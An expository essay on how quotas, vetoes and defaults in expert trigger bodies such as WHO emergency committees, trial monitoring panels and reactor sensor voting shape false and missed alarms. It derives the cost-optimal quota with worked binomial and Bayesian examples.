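# Voting rules and vetoes in expert bodies that trigger safety interventions

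## What a trigger body decides and how it can be wrong

On 21 July 2022, fifteen experts met to advise the World Health Organization (WHO) on whether the spread of mpox, then known as monkeypox, was an international emergency. Nine opposed declaring one and six supported it. Two days later, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, reported that count at a press conference and declared the emergency anyway (WHO, 2022).

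The mpox committee is an example of a trigger body, a group of experts or officials whose vote starts a safety intervention or formally advises that it start. Other trigger bodies monitor clinical trials and can call for a trial to stop. The EU has one for AI, a scientific panel under its AI Act, which met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A trigger body "fires" when it starts the intervention. How often it fires needlessly, and how often it fails to fire when the danger is real, depends on how good its members are. It also depends on factors unrelated to expertise, namely how many votes it takes to fire, who holds a veto, and what happens when the votes fall short.

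### Two states, two actions, two errors

If we treat a danger as either real or not, a trigger body can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm (false positive, or type I error) occurs when the body triggers an intervention although there is no danger. A missed alarm (false negative, or type II error) occurs when the danger is real and the body does not trigger an intervention.

Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2018), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements*, apply this scheme to animals as well as people: a foraging animal may run from a predator that is not there, or fail to run from one that is. They describe each decision-maker by two numbers, the probability of being right when the danger is real (a₊) and the probability of being right when it is not (a₋). If p is the base rate, meaning the probability of real danger before anyone has voted, then overall accuracy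 is

a = p·a₊ + (1 − p)·a₋.

Overall accuracy alone is a poor measure of how useful a safety expert is. If the danger is real one time in a hundred, an expert who never votes to trigger the intervention is right 99% of the time but misses every real danger.

The two numbers also trade off against each other. An expert looks at some cue, such as a case count or a test score, and votes to trigger the intervention once it passes a private threshold. With a lower threshold, the same expert catches more real dangers from the same evidence but also raises more false alarms. A more skilled expert can catch more dangers at the same false alarm rate, but still faces this tradeoff.

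The scheme is crude in at least two ways. Danger comes in degrees, so somebody has to set a threshold and ask whether the risk exceeds it. The scheme also treats each decision as final, while real bodies can often decide again. The mpox committee had already met in June 2022, when eleven members opposed declaring an emergency and three favoured it. Countries had reported 3,040 cases by then, and over 16,000 by the time of the declaration. A "no" from a body like this often means "not yet", and the harm from a missed alarm is then the harm done before the next meeting.

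### A panel of nine

In a hypothetical panel of nine, each member votes to trigger the intervention with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. These probabilities are invented for illustration. The members vote independently. They also vote sincerely, meaning that each follows their own evidence without trying to work out what the other votes might imply.

If one case in ten is dangerous, 1,000 cases include 100 dangerous ones and 900 harmless ones. A member who judges four in five of each kind correctly votes to fire in 80 of the dangerous cases and 180 of the harmless ones. Only 80 of those 260 votes, or 31%, are right, mainly because harmless cases are so much more common.

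Independence here means that within the 100 dangerous cases, knowing one member's vote does not help predict another's, and the same is true within the 900 harmless ones. Across all 1,000 cases the votes are still correlated, as they should be if the members can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones at all. A member votes to fire in 26% of cases overall, but in 38% of the cases where a given colleague does. Independence rules out a shared tendency to err on the same cases, so experts who have all read the same faulty report do not meet this condition.

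Condorcet's jury theorem is a well-known argument for simple majority when members judge independently. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) states that if each juror acts independently and is more likely right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority rule makes the fewest errors when an odd number of members are independent and equally accurate and the two states are equally likely.

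Those conditions are hard for a trigger body to meet. A group that meets to consider an alarm has no reason to expect even odds that the alarm is real. Judging a voting rule by its number of errors also gives a missed epidemic and a needless declaration the same weight, which few people would accept. Marshall and colleagues treat majority rule as one special case among the possible quotas, and that is the sensible place to start.

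### Quotas and blocking groups

The quota is the number of votes, k out of n members, needed to trigger the intervention. For the panel of nine, a simple majority is five votes and unanimity is nine. A supermajority is any quota above a simple majority, such as two thirds (six votes) or three quarters (seven, since 6.75 rounds up).

The number of votes needed to fire also determines the number needed to block. If firing takes k of n votes, any n − k + 1 members can prevent the intervention by holding out, because at most k − 1 votes remain. A smaller group cannot, because the other members still have at least k votes.

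| Votes to fire (of nine) | Members who can block | Name of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Any member can fire alone |
| 2 | 8 | |
| 3 | 7 | |
| 4 | 6 | |
| 5 | 5 | Simple majority |
| 6 | 4 | Two-thirds supermajority |
| 7 | 3 | Three-quarters supermajority |
| 8 | 2 | |
| 9 | 1 | Unanimity to fire |

Game theorists generalize this by treating a voting rule as a list of "winning coalitions", the groups that can carry a motion if all their members vote for it. *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power* (2013) defines the dual of a rule as the list of groups without which the remaining voters cannot win. In a trigger body, these are the blocking groups. The dual of a k-of-n rule is an (n − k + 1)-of-n rule, and the dual of that is the original rule. A reader who knows which groups can fire the trigger can therefore work out which groups can block it, and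 vice versa.

In the table, a majority of members means five of all nine, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A majority of members "present and voting" is easier to reach. If one of the nine is absent and two abstain, four votes out of six are enough. The International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs WHO's emergency declarations, use this formula for one of their expert committees, as amended in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024). Absences are also ordinary. Eight of the nine members of WHO's emergency committee on polio attended its January 2026 meeting, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

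### Unanimity to do what?

Each member has a veto over firing at the bottom of the table, where firing takes all nine votes, and can block the intervention alone. At the top, where one vote is enough, each member has a veto over continuing and can stop the risky activity by firing the trigger alone. People can describe both rules as unanimity.

A nine-member panel overseeing a drug trial could follow either of two rules. Under Rule A, the trial stops only if all nine members vote to stop it. Under Rule B, it continues only if all nine vote to continue. If the drug is dangerous, the panel stops the trial about 13% of the time under Rule A and almost always under Rule B, but Rule B also stops 87% of harmless trials. Whether unanimity is cautious, or a veto makes things safer, therefore depends on which action needs the votes.

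*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) concludes that the rule for accepting should be stricter when false acceptances are more harmful. The AI agents in that work vote to accept, so accepting something dangerous amounts to a missed alarm. A stricter rule for accepting makes it easier to block. If acceptance takes eight votes of nine, for example, two members are enough to block it. For a trigger body that votes on whether to fire, the finding therefore supports a lower quota, though it is easy to misread as advice to raise it.

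A single office can also hold a veto. *Characterization of threshold functions* (2016) defines a voter with a veto as one who belongs to every winning coalition. If the panel's chair has five votes and the other eight members have one each, the quota determines what the chair can veto. If firing takes nine votes, the chair has a veto over firing, because the other eight cannot reach nine without the chair, though the chair also needs four of them. If firing takes five votes, the chair has a veto over continuing, because the chair can fire alone. Any five of the others can also fire without the chair.

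The default is what happens if the votes fall short. Suppose a nine-member panel splits five to four on whether to fire the trigger. If firing and not firing each required six votes, neither side would have enough, and the default would apply. If each required four, both sides would have enough. Only a quota of five produces exactly one winner for every split of the nine votes. *The topology of simple games* (2025) calls such a rule both "proper" (two opposed sides can never both win) and "strong" (they can never both lose). Any other quota makes one action easier to reach than the other, and whoever writes the rule has to choose which action to favour.

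Usually an intervention starts only if enough members vote for it, but under a reverse voting rule it starts unless enough members vote against it. When all nine members of a body vote, requiring six objections to block an intervention is the same as requiring four votes to start it. The two rules can give different results when members are absent. If three members are absent and the other six split evenly, the intervention does not start under the ordinary rule, because it has only three of the four votes it needs. It does start under the reverse rule, because three objections are too few to block it.

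### Deciding and advising

Some trigger bodies make the decision themselves, and the intervention starts once enough members vote for it. Others only advise an official, who decides whether to intervene. Under Article 49 of the International Health Regulations, the emergency committee gives its views and the Director-General makes the final determination. At the WHO press conference, Tedros said "the committee doesn't decide" and described the count of nine to six as the result of a *tour de table*, a check on where members stood, rather than a vote.

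Tedros then called himself a tie-breaker, although the committee had split nine to six against. He acknowledged that the opponents had a simple majority, but the committee works towards consensus and had not reached one. The same fifteen opinions amount to a "no" if triggering the intervention takes a simple majority of eight, a "yes" if it takes a third of the members, and no advice if only a consensus counts as advice.

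An official may also act before consulting the advisory body. In May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before convening a committee, which WHO (2026) described as the first time a Director-General had done so. The committee met two days later and agreed. An advisory body's votes and the official's decisions can therefore have different error rates, and how closely the two match depends on how often the official waits for the advice and follows it.

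### Votes on facts and votes on action

A count of hands often mixes the question of whether the risk is above the line with the question of whether to stop, as the mpox count did. In the committee's report, which WHO (2022) published with the declaration, members in favour argued that the outbreak met all three legal criteria for an emergency: it was extraordinary, it put other countries at risk through international spread, and it might require a coordinated response. Members against made some factual points, such as that severity seemed low and that cases in some countries were levelling off, but they also argued that a declaration would do harm. It could stigmatize men who have sex with men, especially in countries that criminalize homosexuality, and it could set off public demand for vaccines that needed careful use. A member could believe that the outbreak met every criterion and still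 oppose declaring an emergency, and the nine-to-six count doesn't show how many did.

The outcome can depend on which question is put to the vote, even when nobody changes their mind. *The doctrinal paradox* illustrates this with a committee of three, and the same problem can arise with nine. Suppose that triggering the intervention makes sense only if the danger is real and, given a real danger, the intervention would do more good than harm.

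| Members | Is the danger real? | Would firing do more good than harm? | Should we fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three | Yes | No | No |
| Three | No | Yes | No |
| Votes in favour | 6 | 6 | 3 |

With a quota of five, a panel that votes on each question separately answers yes to both by six votes to three and triggers the intervention. A panel that votes directly on the action rejects it by six votes to three. The two procedures also give different results at quotas of four and six. At three or below, both trigger the intervention, and at seven or above, neither does.

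A more basic reason to keep the questions apart is that they differ in whether they have a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind results like Condorcet's. "Is the risk above the line?" has a correct answer, at least in principle. "Should we stop?" depends partly on how much each member minds a false alarm compared with a missed danger, and two members who agree on every fact can differ on that without either being mistaken. When they differ in this way, an error rate has no clear meaning.

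One remedy is to have the experts vote only on the fact, and to weigh the harms beforehand, when the quota is set. The drawback is that experts often know much about what an intervention will do. The worry about stigma in 2022, for example, was a judgement about how patients and governments would behave, which epidemiologists are better placed than most to make. A body that asks its members only about the disease loses that knowledge unless somebody else collects it. The panel of nine votes only on the fact, so any view about which error is worse has to be built into the quota.

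## How the number of votes required changes both kinds of error

Because the members of the panel of nine vote independently, the binomial distribution gives the probability of any number of votes to fire. If each of n members votes to fire with probability x, the probability of at least k votes is

P(k or more) = Σ C(n, j) · xʲ · (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summing over j from k to n.

The term xʲ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʲ is the probability that j particular members vote to fire and the others do not, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick those j members. For the panel of nine, x is 0.2 in harmless cases, and the sum is the false alarm rate. In dangerous cases, x is 0.8 and the sum is the chance of catching the danger, so the missed alarm rate is one minus the sum.

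| Votes to fire (of nine) | False alarms (% of harmless cases) | Missed alarms (% of dangerous cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 56 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 26 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 8.6 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 26 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 56 |
| 9 | 0.00005 | 87 |

The two columns mirror each other because members are equally good at recognizing dangerous and harmless cases. With a simple majority, the panel makes each error 2% of the time, a tenth of a single member's rate.

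Raising the quota by one vote, say from five to six, changes the outcome only in cases with exactly five votes, which no longer trigger an intervention. The panel avoids false alarms in the harmless five-vote cases but misses the dangerous ones. A higher quota therefore cannot reduce false alarms without increasing missed dangers. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, prove this tradeoff for committees of any size that accept or reject projects. Their "type I error" is rejecting a good project, so readers who apply their results to a trigger body have to swap the labels.

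The further the quota moves from the middle, the more each step adds of one kind of error for every point it removes of the other. Lowering the quota from five to four adds 6.6 percentage points of false alarms and removes 1.7 points of missed alarms, a ratio of four to one. Lowering it from four to three adds 17.6 points and removes less than 0.3, a ratio of 64 to one. Each further step multiplies the ratio by 16.

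### More members and better members

Reducing both errors at once takes more information. If the nine members were right 90% of the time instead of 80%, a simple majority would make each error in about 0.09% of cases. Adding members who are right 80% of the time also reduces both error rates, from 2.0% to 1.2% with eleven members and a quota of six, and to 0.4% with fifteen members and a quota of eight.

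The quota has to rise along with the membership, though. If the panel grows to eleven and the quota stays at five, missed alarms fall to 0.2% but false alarms rise to 5%. Adding members without raising the quota is much like lowering the quota of the old panel, and a body that does this may not notice the effect.

Condorcet's jury theorem dates from 1785. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), he used it to argue that a correct decision becomes more likely as more people take part. The theorem also shows, as Shapley and Grofman (1984) state in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, that if members are right less than half the time, the accuracy of a majority vote falls towards zero as the group grows. If nine members are each right 40% of the time, their majority decision is right only 27% of the time.

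Adding members can reduce a body's errors only so far, even when the members are good. Sah (1991) compares organizations to machines built from unreliable parts. The Moore–Shannon theorem in engineering shows that unreliable components can make a completely reliable system, but only with an infinite number of them, which Sah points out would mean an infinite cost. The result also requires members who do not share errors.

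### Deriving the best quota

The best quota minimizes the total expected harm from both errors. Let b be the base rate (p in the accuracy formula of Marshall and colleagues), let p now be the members' accuracy, and let R be the harm of a missed alarm divided by the harm of a false alarm. Where R comes from is a separate problem. Given b, p and R, the best quota follows from Bayes' rule in four steps.

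1. Before anyone votes, the odds of danger are b/(1 − b). With a base rate of 5%, they are 1 to 19.
2. Each vote to fire multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), because members cast such votes that many times more often in dangerous cases than in harmless ones. For p = 0.8 the factor is 4. A vote against divides the odds by the same factor. After k votes to fire and n − k against, the odds of danger are therefore [b/(1 − b)] · [p/(1 − p)]²ᵏ⁻ⁿ.
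3. Firing does one unit of harm if there is no danger. Not firing does R units of harm if there is. Firing is the better choice when R times the odds of danger is at least 1.
4. Taking logarithms and solving for k gives the rule: fire when

k ≥ n/2 + [ln((1 − b)/b) − ln R] / [2 ln(p/(1 − p))].

The rule starts with a quota of half the members, then raises it if danger is rare and lowers it if missing a real danger would be very harmful. These adjustments are smaller when members are more accurate, because a few of their votes are enough to outweigh the base rate of danger.

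For the panel of nine and a base rate of 5%, the threshold is 4.5 + (2.94 − ln R)/2.77, where R is how many times as bad a missed alarm is as a false alarm. If both errors are equally bad, R is 1 and the threshold is 5.56, so the best quota is six votes. If a missed alarm is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 3.90 and the best quota is four. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is 2.24 and the best quota is three.

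The next table shows what each vote count implies. Its last column gives the smallest cost ratio at which the panel should trigger the intervention with that many votes.

| Votes to fire | Probability that the danger is real | Fire if R is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005% | 19,456 |
| 3 | 0.08% | 1,216 |
| 4 | 1.3% | 76 |
| 5 | 17% | 4.75 |
| 6 | 77% | 0.30 |
| 7 | 98% | 0.02 |

With a base rate of 5%, the danger is real only 17% of the time when five of nine experts vote to fire, even though they are a majority. At R = 10,000, the panel should fire on just three votes, although 1,216 of every 1,217 such cases are harmless.

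Counting the errors in an example checks the formula. Out of 10,000 cases, 500 are dangerous and 9,500 harmless. With a quota of four, the panel raises 814 false alarms and misses 1.5 dangerous cases on average. If each miss counts as 100 false alarms, the total harm is 967 units. A quota of five gives 186 false alarms and 9.8 misses, or 1,165 units, and a quota of three gives 2,503 units. Sah and Stiglitz found that the payoff has a single peak as the quota rises, so a quota of four, which has less total harm than three or five, has the least of any quota.

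Each step in the quota covers a sixteenfold range of cost ratios, so whoever sets the rule doesn't need a precise value for R. Estimates of 100 and 1,000 both lead to a quota of four.

The adjustment is larger when members are less accurate. If the nine were right only 55% of the time and both errors were equally bad, the formula would give a quota of 11.8 votes, more than there are members. Even a unanimous vote would leave only a 24% probability of danger, so the panel should never trigger the intervention and voting is pointless. Conversely, if R is large enough, the best quota is zero and the intervention should start without a vote.

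Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, worked out the best supermajority from the bias towards the status quo, the members' ability and the size of the group. Their result gives supermajorities a justification that doesn't depend on protecting minorities, since even members who all share one goal can do better with a quota of six than with a quota of five.

### When a simple majority is best

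For an odd number of equally accurate members, simple majority is the best quota when (1 − b)/(bR) lies between (1 − p)/p and p/(1 − p). This means that the base rate and the costs together must count for no more than one member's vote. If members are right 80% of the time and the base rate is 5%, simple majority is best for cost ratios from about 5 to 76. That range excludes two of the ratios worked out above, 100 and 10,000, and also excludes 1. For the same members, if both errors are equally bad, simple majority is best for base rates from 20% to 80%.

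The formula adjusts the quota by the same number of votes for a panel of nine as for a panel of ninety-nine. The adjustment is therefore a smaller share of a larger panel, and the effect of ignoring it depends on panel size. When the two kinds of error are equally harmful and the base rate is 5%, the best quota is six of nine (67%), fourteen of 25 (56%) and 52 of 101 (51%). Sah and Stiglitz also find that the best rule moves closer to simple majority as the committee grows, if members' two error rates are equal, and that the quota should rise by half a vote for each new member.

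A fixed fraction such as two thirds therefore suits some panel sizes but not others. For a panel of 25, two thirds rounds up to seventeen votes. With that quota, the panel would miss 4.7% of real dangers, compared with 0.15% at the best quota of fourteen. It would prevent almost no additional false alarms, because the false alarm rate at fourteen votes is already about 0.01%.

Experiments with AI models provide some evidence that the choice of quota matters in practice. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* used 174,384 votes by 28 language models on whether to accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. It estimated each model's error rates on half of the items, chose the quota that minimized expected cost for each committee, and tested it on the other half. The average loss (a cost-weighted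 sum of the two error rates) was 52.50 with these quotas, about 13% lower than the 60.25 with simple majority. The quotas did better even though the calculation wrongly assumed that the models' errors were independent. The weight on false acceptances, which combined cost and base rate, ranged only from a quarter to four, which is narrow compared with what a safety body might face.

### Members who have already made the adjustment

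The formula assumes that members vote only on which way their evidence points, and that the quota accounts for base rates and the harm from each kind of error. Real experts may well weigh these factors themselves. An expert who knows that most alarms are false is likely to want stronger evidence before voting to intervene, and one who dreads missing an epidemic may vote to intervene on a hunch.

Once members do this, their two error rates are no longer equal. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, derive the best rule for such cases. If members vote to fire with probability h when the danger is real and f when it is not, a panel of equally competent members should fire when

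k ≥ [ln((1 − b)/(bR)) + n · ln((1 − f)/(1 − h))] / ln[h(1 − f)/(f(1 − h))].

Setting h = p and f = 1 − p gives back the simpler formula.

Suppose each of the nine members sees a test score, and the scores for dangerous and harmless cases follow two bell curves of the same width. With a cutoff halfway between the curves' peaks, a member votes to fire in 80% of dangerous cases and 20% of harmless ones. But if 5% of cases are dangerous and each member tries to minimize their own errors, they will vote to fire only when the score makes danger more likely than not. This much higher cutoff lowers the rates to 18% and 0.5%, though the members' expertise and evidence are unchanged.

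For this panel, the best quota is two votes if misses and false alarms are equally bad. A quota of six counts the base rate twice, because members already consider it when they vote, and the panel then catches only about 0.2% of real dangers. Even with a quota of two, the panel makes 254 errors in 10,000 cases, compared with 72 for a panel whose members use the halfway cutoff and need six votes. The difference arises because members of the first panel vote "no" on evidence that is suggestive but not convincing, so the vote count loses that information.

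Marshall and colleagues assume members adjust in this way, which explains why their advice seems to contradict the formula. They recommend a quota below half when danger is rare or false alarms are especially harmful, and above half in the opposite case. In their model, both error rates approach zero as the group grows only if the quota, as a share of the members, lies between f and h. A simple majority is outside that range when f and h are both above or both below one half.

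*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) includes a simulation in which danger is present in 70% of cases and both kinds of error are equally harmful. Members then vote to intervene so readily that more than half do so even when there is no danger. A large group under majority rule therefore intervenes every time and is right in 70% of cases, which is worse than one member deciding alone. If intervention requires 75% of the votes instead, accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows.

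Whether a rule of six votes out of nine is strict or lenient depends on what the members think a "yes" means. A panel can ask its members "Does your evidence point towards danger?" or "Would you trigger the intervention?", and the two questions need different voting thresholds.

### Chains of approval

Sah and Stiglitz compared committees with two other ways of organizing decisions, which they call hierarchies and polyarchies. In a hierarchy, a proposal moves up one level at a time and goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead as soon as any one person approves.

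If the proposal is to start a safety intervention, a hierarchy of nine has the same error rates as a nine-member committee that must agree unanimously, and a polyarchy of nine has the same error rates as a committee where one vote is enough. A warning that has to pass through nine levels of management, each of which is right 80% of the time, will fail to reach the top in 87% of the cases where the danger is real. This can happen without anyone being careless, and an organization can in effect require unanimity without ever writing down a quota.

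The amount of work differs. Every member of a committee examines every case, while a hierarchy stops at the first "no" and a polyarchy at the first "yes". With a base rate of 5%, the hierarchy of nine needs an average of 1.4 opinions per case and the polyarchy 4.2, while the committee always needs nine. Sah and Stiglitz went beyond the jury theorem by including the cost of evaluation. In their account, organizations make mistakes because of that cost, since if evaluation were free, they could easily add members until the errors disappeared.

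The hierarchy saves work by discarding most cases after one look, but it also discards one in five real dangers this way, so the saving may not be worthwhile for a safety body. A short chain can still be a reasonable filter if the body cannot review every report in full, but the whole system's missed alarm rate can then be no lower than the first reader's, however good the final panel is.

### Weighting votes by competence

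So far all nine members have been equally accurate. If they are not, giving each of them one vote wastes some of what the better ones know. Nitzan and Paroush addressed this in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), which looks for the best rule for people who share a goal but differ in ability. Shapley and Grofman give the same answer, the log-odds rule. A member who is right with probability pᵢ should have a vote of weight

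wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

In step 2 of the derivation, member i's vote multiplies or divides the odds of danger by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). Taking logarithms turns this into adding or subtracting a weight of ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). The panel should therefore trigger the intervention when the total weight in favour exceeds the total weight against by at least ln((1 − b)/b) − ln R.

A member who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, one who is right 80% of the time has 1.39, and one who is right 90% of the time has 2.20. The 90% member therefore outweighs five 60% members combined. A member who only guesses has a weight of zero. A member who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, which exactly offsets a base rate of 5%.

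Shapley and Grofman consider a group of five in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Letting one of the best members decide alone gives 90% accuracy. Simple majority gives 87.7%, so consulting more people here slightly reduces accuracy. The weighted rule gives 92.7%. In effect, the two best members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

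In another of their examples, three members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the best rule is to follow the third and ignore the others. If the first member improves to 65%, the best rule becomes simple majority. The second member's vote can now affect the outcome, even though that member is no more accurate than before. Each member's weight depends only on their own accuracy, but the influence it gives them also depends on the other members' weights.

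Shapley and Grofman assumed that the two states were equally likely and noted that a special majority would be needed otherwise. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan gave the general result in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1997). As Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich summarize it in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (2002), the best rule is always equivalent to giving each member a weight and setting a quota for the weighted total. If the members are equally competent, the weights are equal and the rule is an ordinary quota of votes.

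Few expert bodies weight their members' votes, and they may lose little accuracy as a result. In an example from Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's 2007 paper, two members are right 65% of the time and three are right 80% of the time. The best weighted rule is then right in 90.2% of cases and simple majority in 89.0%. Weighting also requires an estimate of each member's accuracy, and a body that guards against rare dangers will have few past cases on which to base one. The voting rule often predates the members' appointment. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich mention this and the need for secret ballots as reasons to weight all votes equally.

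Weighting votes by member doesn't capture how sure each member is in a particular case. Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014), in *When Is Voting Optimal?*, point out that a member votes the same way whether 51% or 99% sure. They prove that a weighted vote can match the best possible decision rule only if each member's evidence has at most two possible strengths. If four members of a nine-member panel have evidence that favours danger by 99 to 1, and the other five have evidence that points very slightly the other way, the vote is five to four against intervening. Multiplying the odds gives millions to one in favour of danger, even after allowing for a 5% base rate. A panel could avoid this problem by asking members for probabilities, but it would then depend on them being well calibrated, which is a separate skill.

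### Two-out-of-three voting in reactors

Engineers have the same problem with sensors. A reactor protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor when conditions approach a safety limit. If it does so needlessly, the plant loses production, and if it fails to do so when needed, the core may be at risk. *Reactor Protection System of PWR Design Analysis* describes the usual solution of installing three or four separate channels and shutting down the reactor when two of them signal a shutdown.

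Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) lists the common voting arrangements in the process industry ("2oo3" means two out of three). It explains that designers choose among them by weighing the safety they need against the rate and consequences of spurious shutdowns. The table below assumes, for illustration, that each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a dangerous condition and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and that the sensors share no faults.

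| Arrangement | Needless shutdown | Failure to shut down |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor (1oo1) | 1% | 1% |
| One out of two (1oo2) | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two out of two (2oo2) | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two out of three (2oo3) | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two out of four (2oo4) | 0.06% | 0.0004% |

With two sensors, the designer can only choose which error to reduce, and the other roughly doubles. A third sensor makes it possible to reduce both. Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* explains that two-out-of-three voting tolerates one fault of either kind. If one switch sticks, the other two can still shut the process down, and if one gives a false signal, the other two can prevent a needless shutdown. Two-out-of-four voting sets the quota below a majority. It gives up a little protection against needless shutdowns for a much lower chance of failing to act, which is the better choice under the formula when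 misses do serious harm. Taking one channel out for repair leaves a two-out-of-three system, which still tolerates one fault of either kind.

Voting is easier with sensors than with experts because engineers can test a sensor thousands of times to learn its error rates, whereas an expert on rare dangers may face only a handful of real ones in a career. But the voting logic itself can fail. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a two-out-of-three system that shut down a gas turbine after only one of its three controllers had failed. Such a system tolerates a single failure only while its controllers stay synchronized and can communicate reliably. Otherwise, it shuts the machine down regardless of how the controllers would have voted.

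## When a missed alarm costs more than a false one

Whoever writes the voting rule has to supply the cost ratio used in the formula for the best quota. They can start by comparing the size of the two harms, such as the deaths from an undeclared epidemic and the trade lost to an unnecessary declaration. But it also matters whether anyone can reverse the harm. If a regulator wrongly grounds a fleet of aircraft, it can let them fly again and only the flights in between are lost, but it can't undo a crash.

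The ratio of harm between a missed alarm and a false one also depends on time. A missed alarm does less harm if the body will soon meet again, and a false alarm does harm only until someone lifts the intervention, so temporary measures make false alarms less harmful. Suppose a danger that ran unchecked for twenty months would do harm at a steady rate, adding up to 2,000 times the harm of a false alarm. At a base rate of 5%, the panel of nine should then use a quota of three. If the panel meets monthly and would catch the danger at the next meeting, the ratio falls to 100 and the best quota is four. The ratio doesn't fall if the harm comes all at once, as in an explosion, or if waiting brings no new evidence.

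Missed alarms and false alarms often harm different people, who would weigh the two errors differently, and no formula determines whose losses should count for more. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) gives the example of patients dying of pancreatic cancer, who may worry less about an experimental drug's side effects than a company does when its shareholders would pay for the lawsuits.

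### The precautionary argument for a low quota

The case for a low quota resembles the case for insurance. In *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes the precautionary principle but grants that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster.

1. A missed alarm would do 100 times as much harm as a false one.
2. The panel should choose whichever action has the lower expected harm. At a ratio of 100, that means firing whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 101, or about 1%.
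3. At a base rate of 5%, a vote of four in favour and five against still leaves a probability of 1.3%.
4. The panel should therefore fire on four votes, even though most of its members think there is no danger.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, in effect rejects the first. The strongest form of the precautionary principle requires regulation even if nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein objects that this version leads "in no direction at all", because every step, including inaction, creates risks. Stopping a drug trial, for example, may deprive patients of a drug that works.

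A quota based on the ratio of harm from a missed alarm to harm from a false one avoids this paralysis, because the ratio includes the risks on both sides. But Sunstein's point limits how high the ratio can go. If the intervention has a 1% chance of causing a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent, then a false alarm does at least 1% as much expected harm as a missed one. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 100, however terrible the disaster, and the panel of nine should never set its quota below four. If the chance is one in a million, the limit on the ratio is a million.

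Without such a limit, a high enough ratio makes the panel intervene on almost anything. At a base rate of 5%, a single vote is enough once the ratio passes about 311,000. Above about five million, the panel should intervene even if all nine members vote against, so there is no reason to ask them. Anyone who thinks a danger could end civilization can easily arrive at a number that large. The arithmetic may still be right, but the estimate of R has replaced the experts' judgement. If the nine members were more accurate, and right 95% of the time, a unanimous "no" would be enough to stop the intervention at any ratio up to about six trillion.

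Another objection is that people notice some errors more than others. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an incentive to delay new drugs. Newspapers can write about the identifiable victims of a bad drug, but when the agency fails to approve a good one, people die without anyone knowing that the drug would have saved them. A panel that stops trials has the same incentive to be too cautious, since the patients who lose from a needless stop are hard to identify.

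Members of a body that warns of disasters can have an incentive to stay silent, because a needless warning is embarrassing as soon as the disaster fails to arrive. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. They expect others to blame them for being alarmist and wasting resources if nothing happens. Experts who feel the same way will vote to intervene less often than their evidence justifies, which is a reason to lower the quota whatever the size of the disaster.

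### How many alarms are real

A low quota also changes how recipients should interpret an alarm. The next table shows the results when the nine-member panel judges 10,000 cases, of which 500 are dangerous.

| Quota | Alarms | Real dangers among them | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 486 | 457 | 94% |
| 5 | 676 | 490 | 72% |
| 4 | 1,312 | 498 | 38% |
| 3 | 2,987 | 500 | 17% |
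| 2 | 5,856 | 500 | 9% |

When exactly five members vote to fire, the danger is real only 17% of the time, as noted earlier. The figure for a quota of five is higher, at 72%, because it also includes cases with six to nine votes, in which the danger is much more likely to be real.

The difference matters when a body considers lowering its quota. Lowering it from five to four makes the panel raise 636 more alarms but catch only eight more dangers, even though 38% of all alarms at a quota of four are real.

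If a missed alarm is 100 times as bad as a false one, a quota of four is still the best choice, and a panel that uses it should expect most of its alarms to be false. The share of real alarms falls quickly as dangers become rarer. At a base rate of one in a thousand, only 5% of alarms are real under a quota of five and 1% under a quota of four.

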